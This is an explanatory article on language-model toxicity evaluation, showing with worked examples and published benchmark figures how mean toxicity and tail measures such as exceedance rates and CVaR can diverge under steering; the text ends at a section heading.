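# Why rare toxic outputs and average toxicity can move differently when a language model is steered

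## Toxicity scores, steering and ways to summarise a distribution

In research on language models, toxicity covers text that insults, threatens, demeans or otherwise abuses people. Much of this research takes its definition from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools for online discussion. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Language models learn from large collections of web text, some of it toxic, and they sometimes produce toxic text themselves. To test whether a method reduces this, researchers generate thousands of texts, score each one for toxicity, and report one or two numbers that summarise the scores. The choice of number matters because a method can lower the average score while making the worst outputs more common, or remove the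 worst outputs while barely changing the average.

### How a model produces text, and what steering changes

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. The model studied in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

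Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle a prompt always leads to the same completion. Sampling draws the token at random, with probabilities that depend on two settings, temperature and top-p. The model computes a raw number z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. A T below 1 shifts probability towards the likely tokens, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p and drops the rest. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.02. With p = 0.9, the value in all of Welbl and colleagues' experiments, top-p sampling drops the last two, whether they are offensive or harmless, and the probabilities of the first two rise to about 0.65 and 0.35.

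Steering is any change made at generation time that pushes outputs towards or away from a behaviour without retraining the model. The simplest method filters the model's outputs. In Welbl and colleagues' filter, the model writes up to four continuations of a prompt, and the program returns the first one that a toxicity classifier scores below 0.01; if none passes, it returns the lowest-scoring one. They also tested PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which uses a small add-on classifier to predict toxicity from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes token probabilities. PPLM shifts those activations towards low predicted toxicity while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. Most later work on activation steering uses a cruder method, which multiplies a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, by a factor called the steering strength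 and adds the result to the activations. Welbl and colleagues also tried removing toxic documents from the training data, but this isn't steering because it produces a different model.

### Scorers

The usual scorer has been Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and separately for attributes such as threat, insult and severe toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that 61 used it to evaluate language models. Researchers now need a replacement, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. One candidate is Detoxify, a family of open-source classifiers trained on comments from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. According to the model card for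 Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, a Detoxify model, up to ten annotators labelled each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic.

The other candidate is a judge model, a language model that labels or scores text according to written instructions. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) uses two judges, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, that label each response safe or unsafe. The judge in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) assigns a level from 1 to 5, and the one in *CARE* (2026) assigns a whole number from 0 to 9. These levels can be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 (level 4 of 5 becomes 0.75), but the conversion assumes that the steps between levels are equal.

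All scorers make mistakes, and where those mistakes fall in the distribution matters here. Unitary warns that its classifier will probably flag swearing whatever the tone or intent. Welbl and colleagues point out that cutting a continuation off at a fixed length can leave the first letters of an innocent word, which then set off the classifier. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation, a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. These are false alarms in the upper tail, the small part of the distribution with the highest scores. After strong toxicity reduction, Welbl and colleagues' human raters often disagreed with the high automatic scores that remained, so false alarms probably make up more of the tail as a model becomes less toxic.

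Judge models can be biased. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared Claude Haiku's labels with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. They did not find this bias in chatbot dialogues, so it may matter less for model outputs than for web comments. Human panels are an imperfect standard too. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated.

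### A score is often a probability, and says little about severity

According to Perspective's own explanation, which a user quoted in a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. That insult does little harm, whereas a veiled threat that only some readers recognise could score 0.5 and be far worse. Welbl and colleagues also note that a text scoring 0.7 on Perspective is no more severe than one scoring 0.5, because the higher score only means that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic. A reply in the GitHub thread confirms that Detoxify's scores are probabilities too. This distinction is easy to miss, and *SGM* (2025), for example, describes the Perspective score as a measure of severity.

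Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are good probabilities. Welbl and colleagues call the scores calibrated, which would mean that readers find about 70% of texts scored 0.7 to be toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real body of text, and that the score doesn't track prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. Their objection seems strong for any reading of the absolute scores. It matters less when comparing two methods with the same version of the same scorer, provided that both methods produce similar kinds of text.

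*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that Detoxify gives a wide range of toxic text nearly identical scores near its limit of 1, and reproduces completions that scored 0.9951, 0.9956 and 0.9978. Ranking the worst outputs by these scores is therefore close to arbitrary.

Judge models with a graded rubric are at least designed to measure severity. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, the rubric's top level covers hate speech, severe abuse and threats, while level 2 covers mild informality. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) avoids Perspective for this reason and uses language-model ratings on a five-point scale, which correlated at 0.77 with human ratings in a validation test. This is decent agreement overall, but a correlation over a whole dataset depends mostly on ordinary texts and gives little assurance about agreement on extreme ones.

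### Two layers of chance

A toxicity measurement depends on two random draws, the prompt a user sends and the completion the model samples for it. Suppose two models each give toxic text in 1% of all outputs. The first has a 1% chance of doing so on every prompt. The second always does so on one prompt in 100 and never on the rest. If a user gets a toxic answer and sends the same prompt again, the chance of another toxic answer is 1% with the first model and 100% with the second.

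Let r(x) be the query risk of prompt x, the probability that a completion of x is harmful, meaning that it scores above the threshold. The pooled rate is the average of r(x) over prompts, and very different patterns of r(x) can have the same average. Anyone reporting a summary therefore has to state whether it covers single outputs, prompts, or repeated draws from one prompt. The distribution in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also covers the randomness of human raters, who may judge the same text differently.

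Papers use the term "toxicity probability" for different measures. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, use it for the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions scores above 0.5, here called the any-toxic rate. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for an average score. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's completions, averaged over prompts. Like the any-toxic rate, it depends on how many completions the researcher draws per prompt.

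### Four summaries of the same scores

Suppose a model produces ten outputs, one for each of ten prompts, with these scores in rising order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.55, 0.90

| Summary | Formula for n scores | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of all scores / n | 2.10 / 10 = 0.21 |
| Exceedance rate above a threshold t | number of scores above t / n | for t = 0.5: 2 / 10 = 20% |
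| Quantile (value at risk) at share q | smallest listed score that at least q × n scores do not exceed | for q = 0.8: the eighth score, 0.20 |
| CVaR (conditional value at risk) of the worst share a | sum of the a × n highest scores / (a × n) | for a = 0.2: (0.55 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.725 |

Chen and colleagues express three of these with one formula. If Q(p) is the quantile at share p, the mean is the average of Q(p) over all p from 0 to 1, CVaR is the average over p from 1 − a to 1, and value at risk is Q at a single point. They label CVaR by the start of its range, so their CVaR at 0.8 is the average of the worst 20%. The exceedance rate uses the same curve in reverse, going from a score to a share.

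The summaries respond to different changes. If the top score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the quantile stays at 0.20 and the exceedance rate at 20%, while CVaR drops to 0.575 and the mean to 0.18. Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR because a quantile doesn't measure how bad the outputs beyond it are. However, CVaR and the mean depend on the distances between scores, while quantiles and exceedance rates need only their order. Those distances may not be meaningful if the classifier bunches the scores of the worst outputs just below 1.

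When a yes/no judge scores every output as 0 or 1, the mean and the exceedance rate cannot diverge, because both are the share of ones. *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, for example, reports the fraction of unsafe outputs before and after an intervention, so its experiment has no separate mean to compare with a tail measure.

### What the tail and the mean are each good for

Rare harmful outputs matter when a service produces text at high volume. If it produces one billion outputs a day and one in a million is severely harmful, it produces 1,000 severely harmful outputs every day. Volumes near this are plausible for automated text processing, since Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Even if each of the 1,000 harmful outputs scores 1 where a harmless one would score 0, together they raise the mean by only 0.000001, far too little for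 any ordinary test to detect.

The argument for measuring the tail separately assumes that a few outputs do harm out of proportion to their toxicity scores. Chen and colleagues suppose this when they write that a single rare response can seriously harm individuals or even society. If harm were proportional to the score, total harm would depend only on the mean score and the number of outputs, and a separate tail measure would be unnecessary. The assumption is plausible for threats or incitement but much less so for profanity, and a classifier's upper tail contains plenty of profanity.

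The mean is most clearly useful for detecting mild harm spread across many outputs. If a change makes every output slightly more contemptuous, so that all scores rise from 0.05 to 0.15, the mean triples while the exceedance rate above 0.5 stays at zero. The mean is also steadier on small samples. In a test of 1,000 independent outputs, an exceedance rate of 1% corresponds to ten outputs, and its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the rate. If the mean and standard deviation of the scores are both about 0.2, the standard error of the mean is about 0.006, or 3% of the mean.

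Steady scores can still be inaccurate, though. A study of three American news programmes (abstract in the AI Incident Database) found that Perspective's scores were noisy for text that people judged civil or borderline civil. It concluded that averaging the scores to characterise a source was unlikely to give meaningful results. Most outputs of a modern model are presumably also civil or borderline civil.

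### Three kinds of divergence

In the weakest sense, the mean and a tail measure diverge when they change by different proportions, which happens very easily. If each of the ten scores above is halved, the mean, the quantile and CVaR also halve, but the exceedance rate above 0.5 falls from 20% to zero, because 0.90 becomes 0.45. A new version of the scorer can have a similar effect on unchanged text. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences split into prompts and continuations, and compared the results with the scores published in 2020. The mean score of the prompts fell by about a third, from 0.29 to 0.19. The number of prompts above 0.5 fell by nearly half, from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of full sentences at 0.75 or higher fell by about four fifths, from 25,000 to 5,228. A difference in proportions is therefore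 weak evidence that steering has had an unusual effect on the tail.

In a stronger form of divergence, the mean falls while the exceedance rate or CVaR rises, or the reverse. This happens only if steering lowers some scores and raises others, so halving every score cannot produce it.

In the remaining kind, the mean and the exceedance rate rank two methods differently. Suppose an unsteered model has a mean of 0.20 and an exceedance rate of 5%. Method A lowers these to 0.10 and 2%, and method B lowers them to 0.12 and 1%. Both methods improve on the unsteered model by both measures, but a researcher who compares only means will pick A, whose outputs exceed the threshold twice as often as B's.

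## How the mean can fall while the exceedance rate rises

### The mean as an area under a curve

Plotted for every threshold t from 0 to 1, the exceedance rate, or P(S > t) for a score S, gives a curve that can only fall or stay level as t rises. The area under this curve equals the mean score:

mean = ∫₀¹ P(S > t) dt

An output that scores 0.3 exceeds every threshold between 0 and 0.3, a range of length 0.3. Averaging these lengths over all outputs gives the mean, so the mean equals the exceedance rate integrated over all thresholds. The proof in *useful expectation identity* (2016) swaps the order of two integrals and works for any quantity that is never negative.

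The mean therefore gives every threshold equal weight, while the rate above 0.5 is the height of the curve at one point. If steering lowers the mean but raises the rate above 0.5, the new curve is higher than the old one at 0.5 but has less area under it, so it must cross the old curve and be lower somewhere else.

One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its exceedance rate is at least as high at every threshold and higher at some. When their exceedance curves cross, neither distribution dominates, and which one looks more toxic depends on the threshold. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applies dominance tests to completions of about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, scored on six Perspective attributes. Some of its tests tolerate a limited violation of dominance, which is sensible with noisy data, but these tests may miss a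 crossing confined to rare high scores.

### How far the mean limits the tail

The mean limits how high the exceedance rate can be. If the mean is 0.10, at most 20% of outputs can score above 0.5, because a larger share would bring the mean above 0.10 even if every other output scored 0. In general, the exceedance rate for a threshold t is at most the mean divided by t (Markov's inequality). The rate comes close to this limit only if the outputs above the threshold lie just above it and nearly all the others score 0.

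In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to generate one continuation of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Their toxicity scores clustered near zero with a long upper tail, and 4.2% were 0.5 or higher. By Markov's inequality, a rate of 4.2% requires a mean of at least 0.021. It also allows a mean as high as 0.52, if those 4.2% all score 1 and every other output scores just under 0.5. The mean and the rate can therefore move a long way independently of each other.

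### Constructed case 1: two groups of outputs

Suppose that 99% of an unsteered model's outputs are ordinary and score 0.10, while the other 1% are severe and score 0.90. Steering lowers the score of ordinary outputs to 0.05 but raises the share of severe outputs to 2%.

| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.108 | 0.067 |
| Rate above 0.5 | 1% | 2% |
| 95th percentile | 0.10 | 0.05 |
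| 99th percentile | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean falls by 38% while severe outputs become twice as common. The mean equals the area under the exceedance curve, so the change in that area is the change in the mean. Between thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10, steering lowers the curve from 100% to 2%, which removes 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 from the mean. Between 0.10 and 0.90, it raises the curve from 1% to 2%, which adds back 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. Severe outputs could grow to 6.8% of the total before the mean returned to its original 0.108. Markov's upper bound on the rate above 0.5 can't be used to detect the increase either, because it falls from 21.6% to 13.4% while the actual rate doubles.

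The tail measures give different results. The 95th percentile doesn't reflect the severe outputs because they make up less than 5% of the total both before and after steering. The 99th percentile jumps because the severe share has passed 1%. The CVaR of the worst 1% stays at 0.90 because the worst 1% already consisted entirely of outputs with that score. A researcher who reported only the 95th percentile, or only the CVaR of the worst 1%, would find no deterioration.

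When many outputs have the same score, CVaR can rise, fall or stay the same depending on which of three plausible definitions is used. It rises from 0.26 to 0.39 when it averages exactly the worst 5% of outputs, which means all the severe ones plus enough ordinary ones to make up the share. Averaging every output at or above the 95th percentile would include all outputs here, so CVaR would equal the mean and fall from 0.108 to 0.067. Averaging only the outputs strictly above the 95th percentile would give 0.90 both times.

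In finance, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) warns that most definitions of Expected Shortfall, another name for CVaR, agree for continuous distributions but may differ when the distribution has jumps. Such jumps are common in practice because many models rely on finite samples, as *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* notes. The jumps will be especially large when a judge model uses only five or ten score levels.

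Whether the steered model is safer here depends on how much worse a severe output is than an ordinary one. Suppose harm is proportional to the score for ordinary outputs. Steering then reduces total harm if one severe output does less than 50 times the harm of an output scoring 0.10, and increases it otherwise. The severe output scores only 9 times as high, so the mean shows a clear improvement. But it seems plausible that a credible threat does more than 50 times the harm of a mild insult.

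### Constructed case 2: a wider spread

The exceedance rate can also rise without a separate group of severe outputs if steering makes the scores more variable. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this effect is easier to calculate after converting each score S to its logit, ln(S / (1 − S)), which has no upper or lower limit. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and scores of 0.1 and 0.9 have logits of about −2.2 and 2.2.

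Suppose the logits follow a normal distribution with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Steering moves the mean to −5 and widens the deviation to 2. The median score falls from 0.018 to 0.007 and the mean score from about 0.044 to 0.032. The exceedance rates move in different directions:

| Threshold | Rate before | Rate after | Deviations above the old mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5% | 8.1% | 1.2 |
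| 0.27 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38% | 0.62% | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.0018% | 0.016% | 4.1 |

The curves cross at a score of about 0.27. Steering reduces the exceedance rate for thresholds below that score and increases it for thresholds above. The factor of increase grows with the threshold, reaching about nine at 0.9. The same pattern appears in the quantiles, where the 95th percentile falls from 0.18 to 0.15 and the 99th rises from 0.38 to 0.41.

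Steering lowered the mean logit and widened the spread, which have opposite effects on the exceedance rate. If steering had only lowered the mean, the rate above 0.5 would have fallen from 0.38% to 0.04%. If it had only widened the spread, the rate would have risen to 2.3%. The net effect depends on how far the threshold is above the old mean. For a threshold k standard deviations above it, a rise of d / k in the standard deviation exactly offsets a fall of d in the mean logit. Here the mean fell by 1, so keeping the rate constant would require the standard deviation to rise by 0.83 for a threshold of 0.1, 0.375 for 0.5 and 0.24 for 0.9. It actually rose by 0.5, so the rate above 0.1 fell, while the rates above 0.5 and 0.9 rose.

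Climate scientists know this effect from temperature records. Meehl, Karl and colleagues (2000) explain in *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events* that a 1°C change in the standard deviation affects the frequency of temperatures more than one standard deviation from the mean more than a 1°C change in the mean does. For a modern model, most toxicity thresholds of interest are also more than one standard deviation from the mean.

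This may not carry over to toxicity, partly because a lower mean often comes with a narrower spread. Meehl and colleagues point out that for rainfall, which isn't normally distributed, a change in the mean also changes the variance. Like rainfall, toxicity scores are mostly near zero and never negative. Steering that halved every score would also halve their standard deviation. Case 2 requires steering to widen the spread of the logits, and whether a given method does this has to be tested.

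The ninefold rise at 0.9 also depends on the normal curve still fitting more than four standard deviations from the mean, where ordinary tests produce almost no data. A test of 10,000 outputs would contain on average 0.2 outputs above 0.9 before steering and 1.6 after. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of the model, instead of plain sampling, to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs.

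### Constructed case 3: steering that backfires on some prompts

Steering can widen the spread of scores by lowering toxicity on most prompts and raising it on a few. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the model gives one output for each. Before steering, 900 outputs score 0.10 and 100 score 0.30. Steering lowers the 900 to 0.02 and raises the 100 to 0.60. The mean falls from 0.12 to 0.078, while the share of outputs above 0.5 rises from zero to 10%.

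The large group lowers the mean by 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, and the small group raises it by 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. With the same changes in score, the mean would keep falling until steering raised toxicity on about 21% of prompts. The exceedance rate rises only for thresholds from 0.30 up to just under 0.60. With a threshold of 0.25 the rate is 10% both before and after steering, and with a threshold of 0.7 it is zero both times. The CVaR of the worst 10% doubles from 0.30 to 0.60 and does not depend on a threshold.

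Averages for each group, or pairs of scores for each prompt, would show more than any summary of the pooled scores. The same two pooled distributions could also arise if the 100 outputs that scored 0.30 fell to 0.02 and 100 of the 900 that scored 0.10 rose to 0.60. The mean and every exceedance rate would be identical, but different prompts would be dangerous. A developer who wants to turn steering off where it backfires needs to know which prompts those are.

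It may seem odd that one steering setting can push in opposite directions, but the size and direction of the push usually depend on the text. DExperts, the decoding method that Surana and colleagues replicated, is a clear example. It uses two additional models, an expert trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones, and changes the probability of each token according to

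new probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

where α sets the strength. At α = 1.5, the value in the replication, a token that the expert considers twice as likely as the anti-expert does has its weight multiplied by about 2.8. For a token that the expert considers half as likely, the factor is about 0.35. This helps as long as the two models judge the context correctly. If a veiled insult begins with words more typical of polite comments, the same formula makes the insult more likely.

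In Surana and colleagues' tests, no DExperts output scored 0.5 or higher on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but 1.5% did on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements that express hatred of minority groups without slurs. This is consistent with steering working unevenly, but it doesn't show that steering backfired, because it may only have helped less on ToxiGen. For activation steering, researchers have measured the opposite of the intended effect on some individual inputs, which they call anti-steerable.

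### The reverse: removing the worst outputs

A change can also remove the severe outputs while leaving the mean almost unchanged. The unsteered model from case 2 has a mean score of 0.044, and 0.38% of its outputs score above 0.5. A filter that replaced each of those outputs with one scoring 0.5 or lower would reduce the rate above 0.5 to zero. The mean would fall by between about 0.0004 (1%), if every replacement scored exactly 0.5, and about 0.0023 (5%), if every replacement scored 0.

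Replacing a share p of outputs cannot change the mean by more than p, because no single score can change by more than 1.

The mean can even rise while the exceedance rate falls. In case 1, suppose a filter replaces all the severe outputs with ordinary ones, but a change to the prompt raises the ordinary score from 0.10 to 0.12. The mean increases from 0.108 to 0.12, while the rate above 0.5 drops from 1% to zero. Toxicity has worsened as measured by the mean, but the change would be a large improvement for someone mainly worried about threats.

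### When the exceedance rate cannot rise

If a change does not raise the score of any output, it cannot raise the exceedance rate at any threshold, because any output above a threshold after the change was also above it before. The quantiles and CVaR cannot rise either.

Steering can lower the average score on every prompt and still raise the exceedance rate. Suppose a prompt's outputs always score 0.30 before steering, and afterward 80% score 0.05 and 20% score 0.90. The average falls to 0.22, but the share of outputs scoring above 0.5 rises from zero to 20%. If every prompt behaved like this, a table of averages by prompt would show an improvement in every row.

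The condition is also hard to verify for sampled text, because steering changes what the model writes, and an output from before steering may have no natural counterpart after it. Researchers can compare the two exceedance curves instead. If the curve after steering is at or below the curve before steering at every threshold, they can always pair the outputs so that no score rises within a pair, even if the model never produced them as pairs.

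Even when steering raises no output's score, the mean and the exceedance rate may change by different proportions or rank two methods differently. Suppose that 90% of a model's outputs score 0.20 and 10% score 0.60. One method lowers the 0.20 scores to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged, while another lowers the 0.60 scores to 0.40 and leaves the others unchanged. The first method has the lower mean (0.105 against 0.22), but 10% of its outputs still score above 0.5, compared with none of the second method's.

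## Many completions per prompt: RealToxicityPrompts and its metrics

The constructed cases mostly treated a model's outputs as one pool. Many published toxicity tests instead sample several completions per prompt and record the highest score among them. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced this protocol, and many later detoxification papers adopted it.

### Building the benchmark

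Earlier researchers had provoked toxic text from GPT-2 with nonsense strings, or studied social bias with 60 templated prompts. RealToxicityPrompts was designed to use prompts closer to real uses such as autocomplete. Its prompts come from sentences in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Only about 2% of OpenWebText documents score 0.5 or higher on Perspective, so a random sample would have contained little toxic text. Gehman and colleagues therefore took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens on average, became the prompt. They labeled prompts scoring above 0.5 as toxic and the rest as non-toxic.

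About half of the full sentences score 0.5 or higher for toxicity by design, but less than a quarter of the prompts do. At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore come from sentences that are toxic as a whole, which makes them unlike typical innocent text. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but its results probably overstate how often a model writes toxic text in ordinary use.

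Gehman and colleagues had each model write 25 completions of up to 20 tokens per prompt. A single completion shows only whether the model happened to write something toxic that time. With repeated completions, they could also measure how toxic the worst one is likely to be and how many prompts can lead to toxic text, using a separate metric for each.

Computing time seems to have limited the number of completions to 25 per prompt. GPT-2 needed 0.2 seconds per completion, so generating 25 completions for each of 100,000 prompts would take about six days if run one after another. PPLM needed 14 seconds per completion, and the same job would have taken more than a year. Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 PPLM completions for each of 10,000 prompts.

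### The two measures and the first results

Let s(x, i) be the score of completion i of prompt x, with k completions for each of N prompts. Then:

expected maximum toxicity = (1 / N) × Σₓ max[s(x, 1), …, s(x, k)]

any-toxic rate = (number of prompts whose highest score is at least 0.5) / N

Expected maximum toxicity is the mean of the prompts' highest scores, and the any-toxic rate is the fraction of those scores that exceed the toxicity threshold. The two can therefore diverge in the same ways as the mean and exceedance rate of single outputs.

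Gehman and colleagues tested five models. They ran CTRL, which takes a code for the kind of text to write, once with the code for web text and once with the code for Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Any-toxic rate, toxic prompts | Any-toxic rate, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
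| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

GPT-3 was more than a thousand times as large as the GPT-2 model in this test, yet their results are almost the same. The last column, where about half of the non-toxic prompts led to toxic text at least once, probably attracted the most attention.

With an any-toxic rate of 48%, the share of GPT-2's completions that were toxic could be anywhere from 2.6% to 48%. If r(x) is the query risk of prompt x, all k completions stay below the threshold with probability (1 − r(x))^k, so the expected any-toxic rate is the mean of 1 − (1 − r(x))^k over all prompts. That mean is 48% if every prompt has a risk of 2.6%, but also if 48% of prompts always lead to toxic text and the rest never do.

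The risk varied by prompt. For 327 prompts, every model and every detoxified version of GPT-2 produced at least one completion with a toxicity score of 0.9. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were innocuous but contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of".

### How the number of completions changes the result

According to *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later language model, even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for an application. The any-toxic rate of a model with this average depends on k and on how the risk is distributed over prompts:

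| Completions per prompt (k) | 1% risk on every prompt | 2% risk on every prompt | 1% on average, all from one always-toxic prompt in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 25 | 22% | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 1% |

Two models that produce equally many toxic outputs can have very different any-toxic rates, meaning the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion. With 25 completions per prompt, the rate is 22% if every prompt has a 1% risk per completion, but 1% if one prompt in 100 always produces toxic text and the rest never do. If ten prompts in 100 have a 10% risk and the rest have none, the rate is 9%.

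Changing k can also reverse which of two models ranks as more toxic. Suppose model A has a 1% risk on every prompt, while model B has a 50% risk on a tenth of the prompts and none on the others. B produces five times as many toxic outputs as A. With five completions per prompt, the any-toxic rate is 5% for A and 10% for B. With 25 completions, A's rate rises to 22% and B's stays at 10%. Both rankings are valid, because a user who sends one prompt once is safer with A, while a developer who can find and block the dangerous prompts may prefer B.

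This affects one of the original comparisons. On non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues report an any-toxic rate of 17% for PPLM and 23% for a version of GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text. But PPLM generated only 10 completions per prompt. With 25, its rate could have been anywhere from 17%, if each prompt always or never led to toxic text, to 37%, if all prompts had the same risk. On toxic prompts, its reported 49% could have risen to as much as 81%, compared with 59% for the retrained model. We can't tell from these figures which method was better.

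Expected maximum toxicity also rises with k. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 completions and 0.65 over 100. The any-toxic rate over 25 completions was 33%. Without a prompt, every completion starts from the same point and has the same chance of being toxic. For a 33% rate, that chance must have been about 1.6%, so the any-toxic rate over 100 completions would have been about 80%.

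Neither measure is designed for very rare events. On average, the most toxic of 25 completions is at about the 96th percentile of the model's outputs for that prompt. If a change made one output in 10,000 severe, at most 0.25% of prompts would have a severe output among their 25 completions, and expected maximum toxicity would rise by no more than 0.0025.

The term "toxicity probability" is ambiguous. It usually means the any-toxic rate, and *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training models to avoid toxic text, lists it among the well-understood metrics. *GLaM*, however, uses it for the probability that Perspective assigns to a single continuation. A value of 0.22 could therefore mean that 1% of outputs are toxic, or that a typical output has a 22% chance of seeming toxic to a reader. HELM, a public benchmark that compares many models, avoids the problem by using "toxic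 fraction" for the share of single completions above the threshold.

### Do real models change rank?

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to 17 languages. Their prompts are halves of documents, with an average length of about 400 tokens. They tested 62 models on 5,000 prompts per language, drew 10 completions for each prompt, and reported the average score, expected maximum toxicity and the any-toxic rate. They found similar trends with all three and discussed only the average in detail.

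This is reasonable for large differences. Llama 2 chat models, for example, had low values on all three measures, and base models mostly had high ones. But the measures disagree for several pairs of models in the full results. Each pair in the table below uses the same languages.

| Model | Average toxicity | Expected maximum (k = 10) | Any-toxic rate (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.377 | 34.0% |
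| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.320 | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.184 | 0.370 | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.194 | 0.290 | 23.6% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 0.087 | 0.232 | 12.0% |
| Tulu 2 7B with preference tuning | 0.096 | 0.217 | 9.5% |
| Swallow 7B base | 0.311 | 0.481 | 52.0% |
| Swallow 7B Instruct | 0.159 | 0.429 | 45.4% |

Among the six multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared on widely used languages, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average toxicity and the lowest any-toxic rate. For Mistral and Tulu, the newer or further tuned version had a higher average but a lower any-toxic rate. The results for each of these four versions come from 20,000 prompts, so sampling noise is much too small to explain the changes. Instruction tuning cut the average toxicity of Swallow, a Japanese model, by 49%, but its any-toxic rate by only 13%.

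Languages can also rank differently on the two measures. Jain and colleagues grouped languages by how much text is available for training. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average was higher in the low-resource group than in the medium-resource group (0.216 against 0.207), but its any-toxic rate was lower (27.1% against 28.7%). The smallest Bloomz model had a lower average in the high-resource group than in the medium-resource group, but a higher any-toxic rate. For the other four models, the three groups ranked in the same order on both measures.

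The disagreements between models probably arise because some models vary more than others when they answer the same prompt repeatedly. The gap between expected maximum and average toxicity is 0.20 for Aya and 0.12 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap shrank from 0.19 to 0.10 between the two Mistral versions. A model that writes nearly the same thing ten times has fewer chances to reach a high score, much like the model whose risk all came from one prompt.

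In these data, the mean and the any-toxic rate move in opposite directions. Jain and colleagues did not report the exceedance rate of single outputs. For Mistral, the any-toxic rates are consistent with 4.1% to 34.4% of single outputs exceeding the threshold in v0.1 and 2.7% to 23.6% in v0.2, so the exceedance rate could have fallen or risen. These are also differences between trained models, so they are not evidence about steering.

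### False alarms after strong detoxification

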